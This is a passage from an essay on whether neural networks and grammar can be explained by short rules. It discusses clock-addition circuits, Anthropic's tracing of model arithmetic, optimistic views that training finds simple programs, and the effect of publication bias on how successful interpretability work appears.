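The researchers checked their explanation in several ways. The network's representations of the numbers consisted mostly of the sines and cosines for these circles, and later parts of the network combined them as the trigonometric formulas require. The circles had formed at about the time the network began to get new sums right. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles made the network's answers much worse, while removing contributions that didn't belong to the five circles improved them slightly.

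This is a rule-based account in every sense used here. It is exact and short, a patient person with a calculator could apply it, and the network works that way. But the researchers already had a rule for the right answers, because they had chosen the task, and only had to discover how the network applied it. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that even small changes in a network's design or starting numbers can lead it to a different procedure for the same sums.

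### Inside larger models

Researchers have recovered a similar procedure from language models, which learn arithmetic from sums that happen to appear in text. The models appear to place numbers on a circle or a helix and add them by rotation, according to Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, a blog post that reviews some of this research. But when a model is asked how it got its answer, the explanation it generates describes carrying digits in the usual way, and is no more reliable than the fielders'.

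In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One set of connections estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They selected the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that they could explain a quarter of everything the model does.

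Gyges concludes that researchers can precisely explain very few of the things large models do. In many cases they have identified what a part of a model responds to but have not found a complete procedure. For example, Anthropic found a pattern of activity that appears when a model discusses the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in almost any conversation. That is good evidence about what the pattern represents, but it doesn't explain how the model writes a sentence about a bridge.

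Gyges suspects that explanation will sometimes be impossible. If a system wasted nothing, any correct explanation of it would have to be as large as the system itself. Existing networks may contain some waste, though. The network that learned clock addition worked slightly better when researchers removed parts of its calculations.

### The case for optimism

Some machine learning researchers think clock addition shows what training does in general. They say that training a network amounts to searching for a simple program that explains the examples, built from small steps that the network can reuse and combine. They point to a network for classifying photographs in which a detector for dogs' heads draws on detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. They also argue that a network of practical size could never learn an arbitrary rule for classifying large images, for much the same reason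 that most rules for strings have no short description. Since networks do learn to classify images, these researchers conclude that the task must have a structure that networks can exploit.

One objection is that most networks look like a mess inside. Supporters answer that researchers may be using the wrong tools. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated computer chip that ran old video games. They disabled its transistors one by one and recorded which games stopped working, but this didn't reveal how the chip worked, even though it was running ordinary programs.

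Like Turing's Manchester program, the chip shows that a program can be present even if researchers can't find it, but not that every network contains one. The optimists also count as a program anything made of simple steps that each depend on only a few inputs, however many steps there are. Every network could contain a program in this sense, and all of those programs could still be too long to read.

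The blog post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* makes a related claim about brains. It argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can understand what it does and why that is useful, and then write code that does the same, even though brains probably do some things in ways that nobody will ever untangle. For instance, a small group of nerve cells in crabs and lobsters produces a regular rhythm through very complicated interactions, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

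The argument for the claim is that a circuit is useful only if it exploits some regularity in the world, and people can describe that regularity even if they can't follow the circuit. The post makes the claim more tentatively for instincts, because an instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499 others, and there might be no neat explanation of why it evolved.

The claim is plausible for rhythms but much harder to apply to grammar. Speakers benefit from saying "devoured the apple" rather than just "devoured" mainly because other speakers do the same. The regularity they exploit is therefore the language itself, which may be as complicated as any rule book that describes it. Language models already write good English, but their code hasn't given us readable rules. To get those, we would need to assume that the regularity has a short description, which is the point in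 dispute.

### How far the successes carry over

Researchers tend to study abilities they have a realistic chance of explaining. Nanda and colleagues picked a tiny network and a task with a known answer for this reason. Supporters of the program view accept that such clean results are rare and come from networks with unusually strong constraints. Research on catching made most progress with balls that come straight at the fielder, and the psychologists in Goldberg's study had only 11 numbers to work with.

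Publication probably makes the record look even better, because a team that studies a network for a year and understands nothing has little to write about. Suppose researchers study a hundred abilities and find good rules for ten of them. If they publish nine of the ten successes but only five of the ninety failures, a reader will see nine successes in fourteen attempts and may think that close study usually uncovers the rules. Nobody knows the real proportions, but we can't work out how often such attempts succeed from the successes alone.

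Grammarians can take some encouragement from this record. Biederman long failed to see a difference between the pictures, but he saw it as soon as an expert showed him where to look, so years without progress don't prove that there is nothing to find. But he had lacked one crucial piece of information, whereas linguists have had many good ideas about where to look and have already found rules that cover most ordinary sentences. Based on this record, we should expect them to find more such rules, and more constructions and individual words that those rules don't cover.

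Researchers may also find out how language models, and perhaps speakers, handle some well-defined part of grammar. Subject-verb agreement is promising because linguists already know the right answers fairly well, just as Nanda and colleagues knew the answers to their sums. Researchers are less likely to succeed with constructions whose rules nobody has managed to state.

These cases give no reason to think that the list of exceptions will end. The human studies all left part of the skill unexplained, even though the researchers had a way to check answers that grammarians lack. When chick sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open to find out its sex. If speakers disagree about "as I have made it clear to you", a linguist can ask more speakers or search more text, but can't check the answer against anything other than what speakers say and write.
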